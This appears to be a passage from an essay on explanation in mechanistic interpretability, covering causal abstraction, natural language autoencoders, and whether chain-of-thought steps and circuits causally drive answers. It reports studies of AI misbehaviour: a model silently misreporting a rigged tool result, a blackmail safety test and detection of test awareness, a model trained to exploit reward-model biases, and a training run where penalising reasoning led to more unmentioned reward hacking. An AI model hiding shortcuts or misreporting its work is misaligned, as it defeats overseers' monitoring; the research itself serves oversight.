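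The theorem takes the blocks and a correct abstraction as given, so it can show that two descriptions are equivalent but not that either is true. Redescribing a parasite feature within its block doesn't stop it being one. The theorem also doesn't reconcile readings A and B of the XOR circuit. They group the inputs differently, so no relabelling of P's values turns one into the other.

### Linear maps and sparse circuits

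Allowing only linear maps is a good way to exclude maps that do the task themselves. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the most powerful non-linear map scored close to 100% throughout training, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. But parasite features show that a linear map can still make a model appear to have a mechanism it lacks. Méloux and colleagues also found many explanations without recombining neurons, so allowing only linear maps would not have ruled those explanations out.

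Allowing only linear maps could also exclude correct explanations. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, though they knew of no variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. Researchers who allow only linear maps are assuming that the network stores information linearly, and they need separate evidence for that. Sutter and colleagues say their results tempt them towards the linear view, but they can't formally justify it.

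Another proposal is to choose the sparsest circuit, the one that leaves out the most components. Méloux and colleagues report that neither sparsity nor simplicity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation. Even if one circuit were clearly the sparsest, researchers would still have to interpret it, and a sparse circuit can have more than one reading. The circuit with readings A and B was among the 12 sparsest of 59 in its network. A small circuit that can compute the answer by itself may still not be what the full network relies on, because the other components are running too.

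### Other virtues of a good explanation

Perhaps researchers should judge explanations by more than their fit and size. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect criteria from the philosophy of science, including simplicity, success on new data, and the ability to explain many observations together. They regard these as signs that an explanation is true. They are responding to a case in which two teams studying the same task gave incompatible explanations of the same model.

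Simplicity is the obvious way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, but different measures of simplicity may rank them differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures: the number of entities an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. The ranking also depends on the vocabulary researchers allow. "How many inputs are 1" is a simple description of P, but researchers who allow only two-valued variables can't use it.

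Ayonrinde and Jaburi also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, so that changing a detail makes them worse. For an explanation E and a measure of complexity k, they define

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

and call E hard to vary if no small change to it would increase this score. If an explanation predicts all the data with certainty, the first term is log 1 = 0, so only simplicity is left. An explanation then has to be simpler only than close variants of itself. Several very different explanations could all pass, so this criterion won't necessarily choose between the perfect explanations of XOR.

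They consider compact proofs a more promising method. Researchers use an explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy without requiring much computation. This would probably count against an alignment map that works as a lookup table, because the proof would have to include the table. For XOR, however, a proof can check all four inputs, so the method might not distinguish the rival explanations. No one yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

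### Testing explanations on new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm in a minimal sense even when the alignment map is very contrived, but they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. If a child solves the pair-comparing task with shapes and faces by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect her to succeed with arrows too. An explanation that relies on the system's own way of encoding things should help us predict how it handles new items like these, while one that relies on a contrived map probably won't.

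We can't count on contrived maps being hard to find. Sutter and colleagues learned them for some algorithms, even on untrained models. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that such maps are hard to find, saying that even multi-layered non-linear networks could not learn them in those experiments, but this is true of only one algorithm, which copied the first input and stayed near 50% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

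Testing on new cases is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues tested a non-linear map on sentences with names absent from its training data, its IIA was low. An explanation of why the model wrote "Mary" need not apply to every other name, but the low IIA suggests that the map had memorised how to produce particular names. The choice of new cases matters, though, because the maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names.

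Parasite features are harder to catch with new inputs. They worked on prompts held out of training, and they might well work more broadly, since a model can have general directions for both gender and verb number. New inputs can't settle the XOR case either, because the network has only four possible inputs, apart from random noise. Researchers need new interventions for that case, such as copying P between runs.

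### Accepting more than one explanation

Méloux and colleagues also consider giving up the search for a single explanation. On a pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable as long as they help us predict and control the system. The researchers compare this to classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. These use different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

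If two descriptions of the state variable differ only in their coordinates, we can accept both and use whichever is more convenient. But readings A and B predict different results when researchers copy P from one run to another, so at least one of them is wrong about what the output depends on. We could accept both only if we didn't care about that intervention.

As in the dispute over the "interpretability illusion", being able to control a model's answer is not enough to explain it. With the non-linear maps, researchers could control even untrained models. Changing the supposed carry variable could change Llama's answer from 91 to 81, yet removing the variable barely affected the model's accuracy.

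## Whether a causal test supports the words of an explanation

Researchers can show that a model's answer depends on an internal state by swapping that state for another, but this doesn't show that they have named the state correctly. When they replaced the features they had labelled "Texas" with those they had labelled "California", the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". It would have given the same answer if they had labelled the two groups of features 17 and 18.

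Causal abstraction doesn't solve this problem, because the test doesn't depend on the names of the simple model's variables. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the language model's. This is stricter than matching outputs, but renaming a variable still doesn't change the match.

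Šekrst and Geld imagine an internal state that is active when a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might stand for Texas, for just those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. Researchers could test these labels with prompts about Amarillo, a smaller city in Texas, and Atlanta, a large southern city outside it. Only the label "Texas" predicts that the internal state will be active for Amarillo and inactive for Atlanta. The internal state might also mean something closer to "the answer is Austin". To check this, researchers could copy it into a run where the model is asked for a state's postal abbreviation and see whether the model writes "TX" or "Austin".

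It is harder to check a label that is a whole sentence, such as "the model believes that this is a test".

### Turning an activation into a description

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that writes labels of this kind. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, takes a single activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The second copy, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from this description alone.

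An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in this way. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, and trained both copies on these guesses. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions and penalise it for straying too far from its initial style.

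Let h be the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. The NLAs typically scored 0.3–0.4 after training on Claude's guesses and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Their verbalisers' descriptions often contained invented details. For an activation from a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training.

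### Identifying a state and characterising it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction is no evidence that a description correctly explains what a state does. Their argument has five steps:

1. A description can identify a state, by giving enough information to pick it out, and it can characterise the state, by stating what it does. In their example, a state "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" (identifying), "and it is the model deciding to soften bad news" (characterising).
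2. The reconstruction score measures only how close the reconstructed activation is to the original.
3. The identifying part may be enough for a good reconstruction. In that case, deleting the characterising part would not lower the score.
4. If the characterising words do affect the reconstruction, they raise the score when they bring it closer to the original, whether or not they are true.
5. A description is faithful only if the state really plays the role it describes.

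It follows that a description can score well without being faithful, in the descriptive sense of the word.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 project from the MATS research programme, tests this directly. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one, they asked Claude for its usual guesses about each text. For the other, they asked for false statements related to the text. Another Claude model then judged how many of each trained NLA's claims were true of the text.

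| | Usual guesses | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though over 99% of its claims were false. In the first NLA, the share of true claims fell as reconstruction improved. These results are stronger than Šekrst and Geld need for their argument, because even claims about the text itself, which help to identify a state, were mostly false.

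The false statements usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, the one about the last token, scored 0.67, so the correct last word may account for most of the result. These NLAs were small, but Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was considerably more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme and 24% of its claims about details were true, though its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

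Another experiment on Qwen suggests that false wording doesn't always survive training. The researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's guesses. The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence, but dropped it within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Descriptions have a length limit, so a sentence that doesn't help reconstruction wastes space. A characterising clause that adds nothing, as in step 3, might disappear for the same reason, but a false clause that moves the reconstruction in the right direction, as in step 4, would not.

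Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that reconstruction worsened more when the deleted claim was true. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting a false claim worsened reconstruction more if the claim was related to the text than if it was unrelated, which suggests that the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning rather than to truth. The trends were noisy. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about what a state does.

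### Editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLA descriptions by using them to intervene, which provides evidence beyond the reconstruction score. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description referred to a verse about a rabbit.

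The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ, between the two results. They then added this direction to the model's activation at the line break, with a chosen strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled.

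The result shows that activations at the line break can influence a word several tokens later. It doesn't establish that the model had a "plan" to rhyme with "rabbit". The edited description contained the word "mouse" many times, so the added direction may simply have made that word more likely. "Mouse" also doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the model was no longer completing the rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed another experiment to avoid the problem of promoting a word. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that gave a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting direction at the end of the line of code. The model then gave odd numbers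 much more often than before, and more often than it did with a random direction. Because the edit had not mentioned any particular number, the researchers concluded that the description captured the model's "latent belief" about the situation.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but not that it must be a belief. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model might respond to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The original state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output, and the edit would have the same effect in each case.

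Another problem is that the researchers calculated Δ from two descriptions, not from the activation they were explaining. Suppose an NLA described a state as "the user is French" when the state had nothing to do with the user's nationality, and researchers changed this to "the user is Spanish". The resulting direction might well make the model reply in Spanish anyway. Successful steering therefore shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model, but the original description could still be false.

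Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description is a better test, because the description must then supply everything the model needs from that activation. In the rhyme experiment, this replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The Haiku result is better evidence that descriptions can capture what matters for the ending, but it too could come from promoting the word "mouse" rather than changing a plan.

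For the reward experiment, researchers could add the same direction to a prompt that offers no reward. If the model also avoided even numbers there, the direction would be adding new information, and its effect on the original prompt would be weak evidence about what the original state contained.

### Corroboration by other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat reconstruction as proof. They warn that the verbaliser might infer things that are not in the activation, and that we can't tell which part of an activation produced which part of a description. They recommend looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and checking the resulting hypotheses by other methods. In their case studies, these checks usually support part of a description and leave the rest unresolved.

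In one case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had already worked out 491 and used that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool call and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. But the descriptions also referred to deception, which the graph did not test. The researchers took these references to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, because they appeared only at the token where it misreported the tool's result.

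In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. The discovery explains how the behaviour arose and shows that the NLA was useful. But such data could teach a model to predict the language of the reply from slight cues without forming any view about the user.

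A description is hardest to corroborate when it concerns something nobody can observe directly. One safety test gives Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who is going to replace it. In one run, the model declined and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To check whether NLAs can detect awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of them referred to a test. They made three comparisons:

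- **Tests and real use.** The share of aware transcripts exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never openly mentioned being tested. The share was 4% in real coding sessions.
- **Steering.** The researchers built a direction from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. Adding it raised the share in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share.
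- **Realism.** Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld reply that these results show that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that this state is a belief. A state that represents how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same way. This seems right for the first and third comparisons. Formatting is a less natural explanation of the steering result, because the direction came from a statement about testing. But the verbaliser may simply have recognised the direction the researchers added.

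The coding sessions suggest another rival label, "the topic of testing". Two of the 50 sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The NLA was presumably picking up that topic rather than a belief that the conversation was itself a test.

Šekrst and Geld conclude that the advice to check NLA descriptions by other methods fails in the most important cases. Researchers can check a description of ordinary behaviour, but they have no independent record of a model's hidden goals or unspoken suspicions, except where researchers planted the goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such a model, which other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. AI agents using an NLA could discover this without access to the training data. But the verbaliser began as a copy of that model, so its descriptions may have come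 from what the model had learned about those biases rather than from the activation.

Šekrst and Geld's conclusion is too strong if it means that no evidence could help. Researchers can't observe a belief directly, but they can test for its causes and effects, which should differ from those of a topic or a format.

### Separating rival labels

Suppose an NLA describes a state, S, as the model's belief that it is being tested. The table lists this label and three rivals, with the results we would expect in a hypothetical experiment if each were correct. The first two prompts contain convincing signs that the user is real. For the last column, the system prompt tells the model to reply in French if it is being tested and in English otherwise. The researchers then raise S artificially and repeat the experiment with the languages reversed.

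| What S might be | A real user asks for help designing a test | A real user pastes in an exam question | Effect of raising S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the model is being tested | S is low | S is low | More French, or more English when the rule is reversed |
| The topic of testing | S is high | S is low | No consistent change of language |
| Exam-style formatting | S is low | S is high | No consistent change of language |
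| A tendency to act cautiously | S is low | S is low | More caution under both rules |

The reversal matters because a belief should combine with whatever else the model has been told. If raising S made the model write French under both rules, S would look more like a disposition to write French than a belief. Researchers would also need to raise S by an amount that occurs naturally, as with any added direction.

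Even the full pattern in the first row would leave some rival explanations open. S might represent the statement "this is a test" without the model accepting it. To check this, a user could make that statement in a conversation that otherwise clearly looks real. S should stay low if it is a belief, but rise if it only represents what the user wrote. A sceptic could still deny that language models have beliefs, but that disagreement would be more about what counts as a belief than about how S works.

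A correct label would not by itself explain why the model declined to blackmail the engineer, because the model might believe that it is being tested and decline for some other reason. To show that the belief caused it to decline, researchers would have to lower S and see whether the model then chose blackmail.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a first step that takes less effort. Researchers edit only the characterising clause of a description and run the edited description through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score gives that clause no support, and they should mark it as unverified. If it does change, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check the clause against the model's behaviour. This would catch clauses that don't affect the reconstruction, but even when a clause passes, steering may have added information that was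 never in the original state.

The improved Jacobian lens described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates* could also help, as a second method of reading activations. It uses a linear map at each layer to read out concepts as individual tokens, which leaves less room for an invented story than a verbaliser's output does. If it also produced "test", that would be evidence that the NLA's explanation has the right subject, but a single word could not show whether the activation encodes a belief about testing or only the topic.

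Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Opus 4.6 before release, and its interpretability team now prioritises this kind of safety work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that such changes make it more urgent to improve and use monitors that inspect activations directly. A monitor can be useful even if its labels are slightly wrong, as long as the states it flags tend to accompany misbehaviour. The team also uses interpretability to investigate why a model misbehaved, which often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time. In these investigations, mistaking a topic for a belief would give the wrong explanation.

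## Whether the causal relation holds when conditions change

Even if researchers find a cause of a model's answer and label it correctly, it may have that effect only in some conditions. A written step might change the answer to a hard problem but not an easy one. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, calls a generalisation invariant if it continues to hold when we intervene on the variables it mentions. One of his examples is an equation for the height of a plant:

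height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + error

If an equation relating a plant's height to the water it receives describes a causal relation, giving the plant slightly more water should raise its height by a₁, the coefficient on water, times the extra amount. The equation fails for very large changes, or if someone heats the plant to 1,000°C. Woodward thinks it can still explain the plant's height within its range, even if nobody can say exactly where that range ends. Coulomb's law of electric force also breaks down at very small distances, so he sees the difference between the law and the plant equation as one of degree, with a wider range giving a deeper explanation. In *Law and Explanation in Biology*, Woodward similarly argues that explanatory generalisations in biology must be invariant but need not be laws.

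A generalisation can survive irrelevant changes without describing a causal relation. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true whatever the weather, but putting a penny in the pocket would not turn it into a dime.

Woodward also uses invariance to choose between explanations that fit the same observations. In a simplified version of his example, X affects Y and Y affects Z, so that Y = bX and Z = cY. The equations Y = bX and Z = dX fit equally well if d = bc. But if someone changes b, d has to change too, while c stays the same. Only the first pair of equations implies that changing Y directly would change Z.

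The Dallas case has the same structure. Suppose researchers edited the model so that its Texas features promoted "Houston" instead of "Austin". If the model works out the state first, its answer should change for every city in Texas. If it associates each city separately with "Austin", the edit should make no difference.

### Breadth and guidance

A causal relation can also depend on background conditions, which are circumstances that neither the cause variable nor the effect variable represents. Philosophers often call a relation stable if it still holds when these conditions change. Blanchard and colleagues argue that "stable" covers two separate virtues, breadth and guidance.

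One generalisation is broader than another if it holds in all the same circumstances and others too. If a gene made people take risks, for example, it would lead to bungee-jumping only in people who could afford it and lived near a suitable place. "The gene causes risk-taking" would therefore be broader than "the gene causes bungee-jumping".

A generalisation that states a condition is a better guide than one that leaves it out. For example, high cholesterol causes heart disease only when the cholesterol is low-density. Stating this condition tells us which cases to exclude, though it doesn't add any.

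Blanchard and colleagues connect breadth and guidance to different aims. A broad generalisation shows that the outcome would have occurred even if many details had been different, while a guiding one shows which details the outcome depended on.

A model's internal state can lead to an answer in a broader range of circumstances than a written step can. Suppose the written word "Texas" leads to "Austin" only by activating the model's Texas features. "Dallas" in the prompt can activate those features too, so the link from the features to "Austin" would hold in more circumstances than the link from the written word. Similarly, pregnancy causes pulmonary embolisms only by causing thrombosis, which smoking can also cause, so the link from thrombosis to embolism is broader than the link from pregnancy to embolism.

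### Corrupting a step in easy and hard problems

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) reports the most extensive test of whether a trace's influence depends on the task. Jia and Mu took problems that Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They corrupted one step in each solution. For example, they might change a step so that a woman buys seven more apples instead of three. They then deleted everything after the corrupted step and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or give a wrong answer.

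The experiment used three problem sets, GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). It was also repeated on Llama-3.1-8B and on a small DeepSeek model trained specifically to reason. The table shows how often a corrupted step led to a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets.

| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
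|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors carried through more often on collections where the model was normally less accurate. But Jia and Mu corrupted the GSM8K problems by changing numbers or operations, and those in the other collections by inserting text, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. The kind of corruption might therefore explain the difference.

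They checked this in several ways. All five kinds of inserted text caused more wrong answers on BBH than on MMLU, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Within MMLU, where the format is always the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a subject called global facts. They also tried both kinds of corruption on GSM8K and on the multistep arithmetic task from BBH:

| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
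|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Inserted text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Finally, they fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations. Task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained deviance, the kind of corruption for 0.8%, and their interaction for 0.4%. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model fits the data, so these are shares of the improvement in fit rather than of all the variation.

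The 98.8% figure makes difficulty look more decisive than it is. Jia and Mu represented difficulty by ranking four groups of tasks, so anything else that differed between the groups also counted as difficulty. The group they ranked hardest, multistep arithmetic, contained only numerical corruptions in this analysis. In the matched comparison, results on multistep arithmetic differed by 45.9 points between kinds of corruption, whereas results with inserted text differed by only 12.1 points between the two tasks.

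Jia and Mu suggest that changing a number matters most when the task is arithmetic. On two other BBH tasks, evaluating Boolean expressions and counting objects, corrupting numbers caused slightly fewer wrong answers than inserting text. A step's influence therefore seems to depend on what the task requires as well as how hard it is. The comparison within MMLU is the best evidence for the effect of difficulty, and Jia and Mu also consider it their cleanest comparison.

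The DeepSeek model shows that difficulty is not the only relevant condition. It normally answered only 20.2% of BBH problems correctly, yet corrupted steps led it to wrong answers less than half as often as they did Gemma. Jia and Mu attribute this to training that taught the model to check its work. However, they had only 1,603 continuations from this model and kept only traces with at least four steps, which changed the mix of MMLU questions.

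### What counts as carrying an error through

Some of the labels for these outcomes are more reliable than others. Jia and Mu used another language model to judge whether Gemma had ignored an error or corrected it. Depending on its instructions, this model labelled from 4.0% to 89.2% of the continuations with a right answer as ignoring the error. The instructions did not affect the count of wrong answers.

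Two people also labelled 500 continuations. They always agreed on which ones carried the error through, and matched the published labels 96.2% of the time. But they rejected 40% of the sampled errors on BBH, because the automatic scoring had misread right answers given as words or option letters. In a random sample of 60 continuations, they put the rate for BBH at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. Their rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order stayed the same but the differences shrank.

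A wrong answer also may not follow from the corrupted step. On a hard problem, almost any disturbance might make the model fail. Words and numbers from the corrupted step reappeared more often when the model went wrong, but on BBH the rate rose only from 0.8% to 1.7%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used a stricter test when they patched written steps in lookup problems, counting only the answer they had predicted.

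The 3.9% rate on GSM8K shows that a wrong step rarely spoils Gemma's answer to an easy problem, but it doesn't show that Gemma's correct steps had no effect. As in the addition experiment by Kang and colleagues, a model may detect and ignore a wrong step, sometimes without mentioning the error in its output, even if it would have used a correct one.

Even with these limits, the results count against an unqualified claim that the trace causes the answer. The claim may be true of Gemma on abstract algebra and usually false of it on high-school psychology. Across all the problems, a corrupted step led to a wrong answer 27.8% of the time, but this average hides the difference between subjects. Blanchard and colleagues point out that two causal relations can be equally strong on average even if one holds throughout a population and the other holds only in part of it.

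A more useful claim would be that a wrong step often changes the answer when the problem is near the limit of the model's ability. This claim covers no additional cases, but we can use it to predict when the answer will depend on the step. The range of such problems varies by model, since a problem that is hard for Gemma may be easy for a stronger model. To explain a single answer, we only need to know whether it depended on the step in that problem.

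### Early and late steps

The influence of a step can also vary with its position. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, cut the trace after it, and measured the model's confidence without letting it reason further. Let m be the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the most likely wrong one, in units that allow comparison between models. Their measure of influence is

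100 × (m with the original trace − m with the corrupted trace) / |m with the original trace|

A value of 50 means the corruption halved the gap. A negative value means the model became more confident in the right answer.

They tested three models on matching brackets, logical deduction and GSM8K. They report that influence peaked 70–85% of the way through the trace, and that later steps contributed little or even made the right answer less likely. Their detailed results are less uniform:

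| Step with the most influence | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8 steps) | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Brackets (12 steps) | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logical deduction (16 steps) | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Influence peaks between 63% and 100% of the way through. In two of the nine cases it peaks at the last step, so it doesn't fade at all, and in two more only one step follows the peak.

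Jia and Mu found a different pattern. Corrupting a step a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% halfway through and 22.5% three-quarters of the way through. This is partly because an early error can affect more later steps. The rate of wrong answers was 19.7% when one or two steps remained and 41.0% when nine or more remained.

The studies probably differ because of what happened after the cut. Jia and Mu let the model continue, so it could recover or make matters worse. Ye and colleagues did not, so their measure combines the effect of the corrupted step with that of the missing ones. They acknowledge that a low value could mean that the model did not rely on a step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

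Both groups tested Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K. Jia and Mu found that a corrupted step led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, while Ye and colleagues found that corruption reduced the gap by 61.5% on average. These results are compatible if Gemma can usually recover from a corrupted step when it can keep reasoning. In that case, whether the answer depends on a step is partly determined by how much the model can write afterwards.

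The same kind of trace can also matter for one model and not for another. On logical deduction, corrupting the trace reduced the gap by an average of 20.6% and 84.3% in the other two models. In Gemma it widened the gap by an average of 52.5%, even though Gemma answered 99% of these problems correctly. A model can therefore produce a trace and answer correctly even when it would have favoured the right answer more strongly without the trace.

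### Training as a background condition

These experiments hold each model's weights fixed. Further training changes the weights, and a relation between a model's reasoning and its answers may no longer hold afterwards. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the task as intended.

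Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often it used related terms, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

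If the signs accurately track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. On these figures, the fall in shortcut-related language is much larger than the fall in disclosed shortcuts, and it gives no indication that the total rose.

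In a similar run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the comparison includes only two runs.

The model mentioned about 89% of the shortcuts it took at the start of training and 64% at the end. Someone who checked traces early in training and relied on them later would have missed more shortcuts than they expected. This result concerns descriptive rather than causal faithfulness.

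A generalisation would give more guidance if it specified that the relation depends on training not penalising what the model writes. Google cites this run as an example of why it avoids such penalties. This dependence does not undermine an explanation of one answer from a finished model, whose training is fixed, but researchers need to repeat their tests after training a new version.

### Whether circuits survive new prompts and ablations

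Circuits raise the same problem, because researchers identify each one using particular prompts and a particular way of intervening. To compare two circuits, they often use the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or about 0.67.

Small changes in the prompts can produce a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that repeatedly resampling the same set of prompts produced circuits with an average error of 0.440, the highest of any sampling method tested. Paraphrasing the prompts or drawing on a broader "meta-dataset" gave more consistent results. With the meta-dataset, the average Jaccard index was 0.790, but the error was still 0.300.

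The circuit a method finds can depend on details that should be irrelevant. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports substantially different circuits after changing only the order in which a search method examined attention heads within each layer. With another method, the circuits varied when only the names changed in sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes similar problems in image recognition, where a circuit identified from photographs of crocodiles on land may work poorly for crocodiles in water.

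Some of these findings reveal a weakness in the search method rather than instability in the model's own causal relations. Changing the order of a search doesn't change the model, so a different result must come from the method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) supports this reading. Using four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, it found that a modified search method gave more consistent circuits without noticeably worsening their fit to the model. But it also found that different sentence templates activated distinct circuits. The model itself seems to work differently across templates, so a circuit for one template may not explain the model's answers to another.

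Circuits can also look different while sharing the connections that matter for the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) identified separate circuits for five sets of inputs to the same task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The connections that appeared in at least three of the five circuits recovered, on their own, an average of 99.6% to 103.8% of the original circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. Keeping only the connections common to all five worked much worse, so requiring complete overlap would have hidden the common mechanism.

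Some circuits change little when the search for them is repeated. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living things from objects, repeating the search with three random seeds and different subsets of prompts. The average overlap in connections ranged from 0.86 to 1.0. These repetitions all concerned the same concept, so they don't show whether circuits for other concepts are as stable.

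The choice of ablation can matter more than the choice of prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a software toolkit for studying circuits, reports results for twelve circuits in several families of models. All twelve scored at least 0.91 when tested by patching, and overlap between random seeds was 0.80–0.92. But when researchers set everything outside each circuit to zero, the scores ranged from 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 in Phi-2, both on the task of choosing between two names. In the study of subject–verb agreement, circuit accuracy also fell to 0.33–0.51 when researchers used zero ablation.

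If a circuit scores low when the rest of the network is set to zero, its success depends on what the rest is doing. The circuit may still be correct, since the rest of the network would rarely be inactive in normal use. Phi-2's circuit can apparently produce the right name with everything else off, while Gemma's needs some activity from outside the circuit. An explanation of Gemma's answer should include that condition.

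All of these comparisons keep the trained model fixed, so they don't show whether a circuit would survive retraining. Zaghw and colleagues transferred edits between independently trained networks, which is encouraging but weak evidence about language models.

### Does invariance always favour the lowest level?

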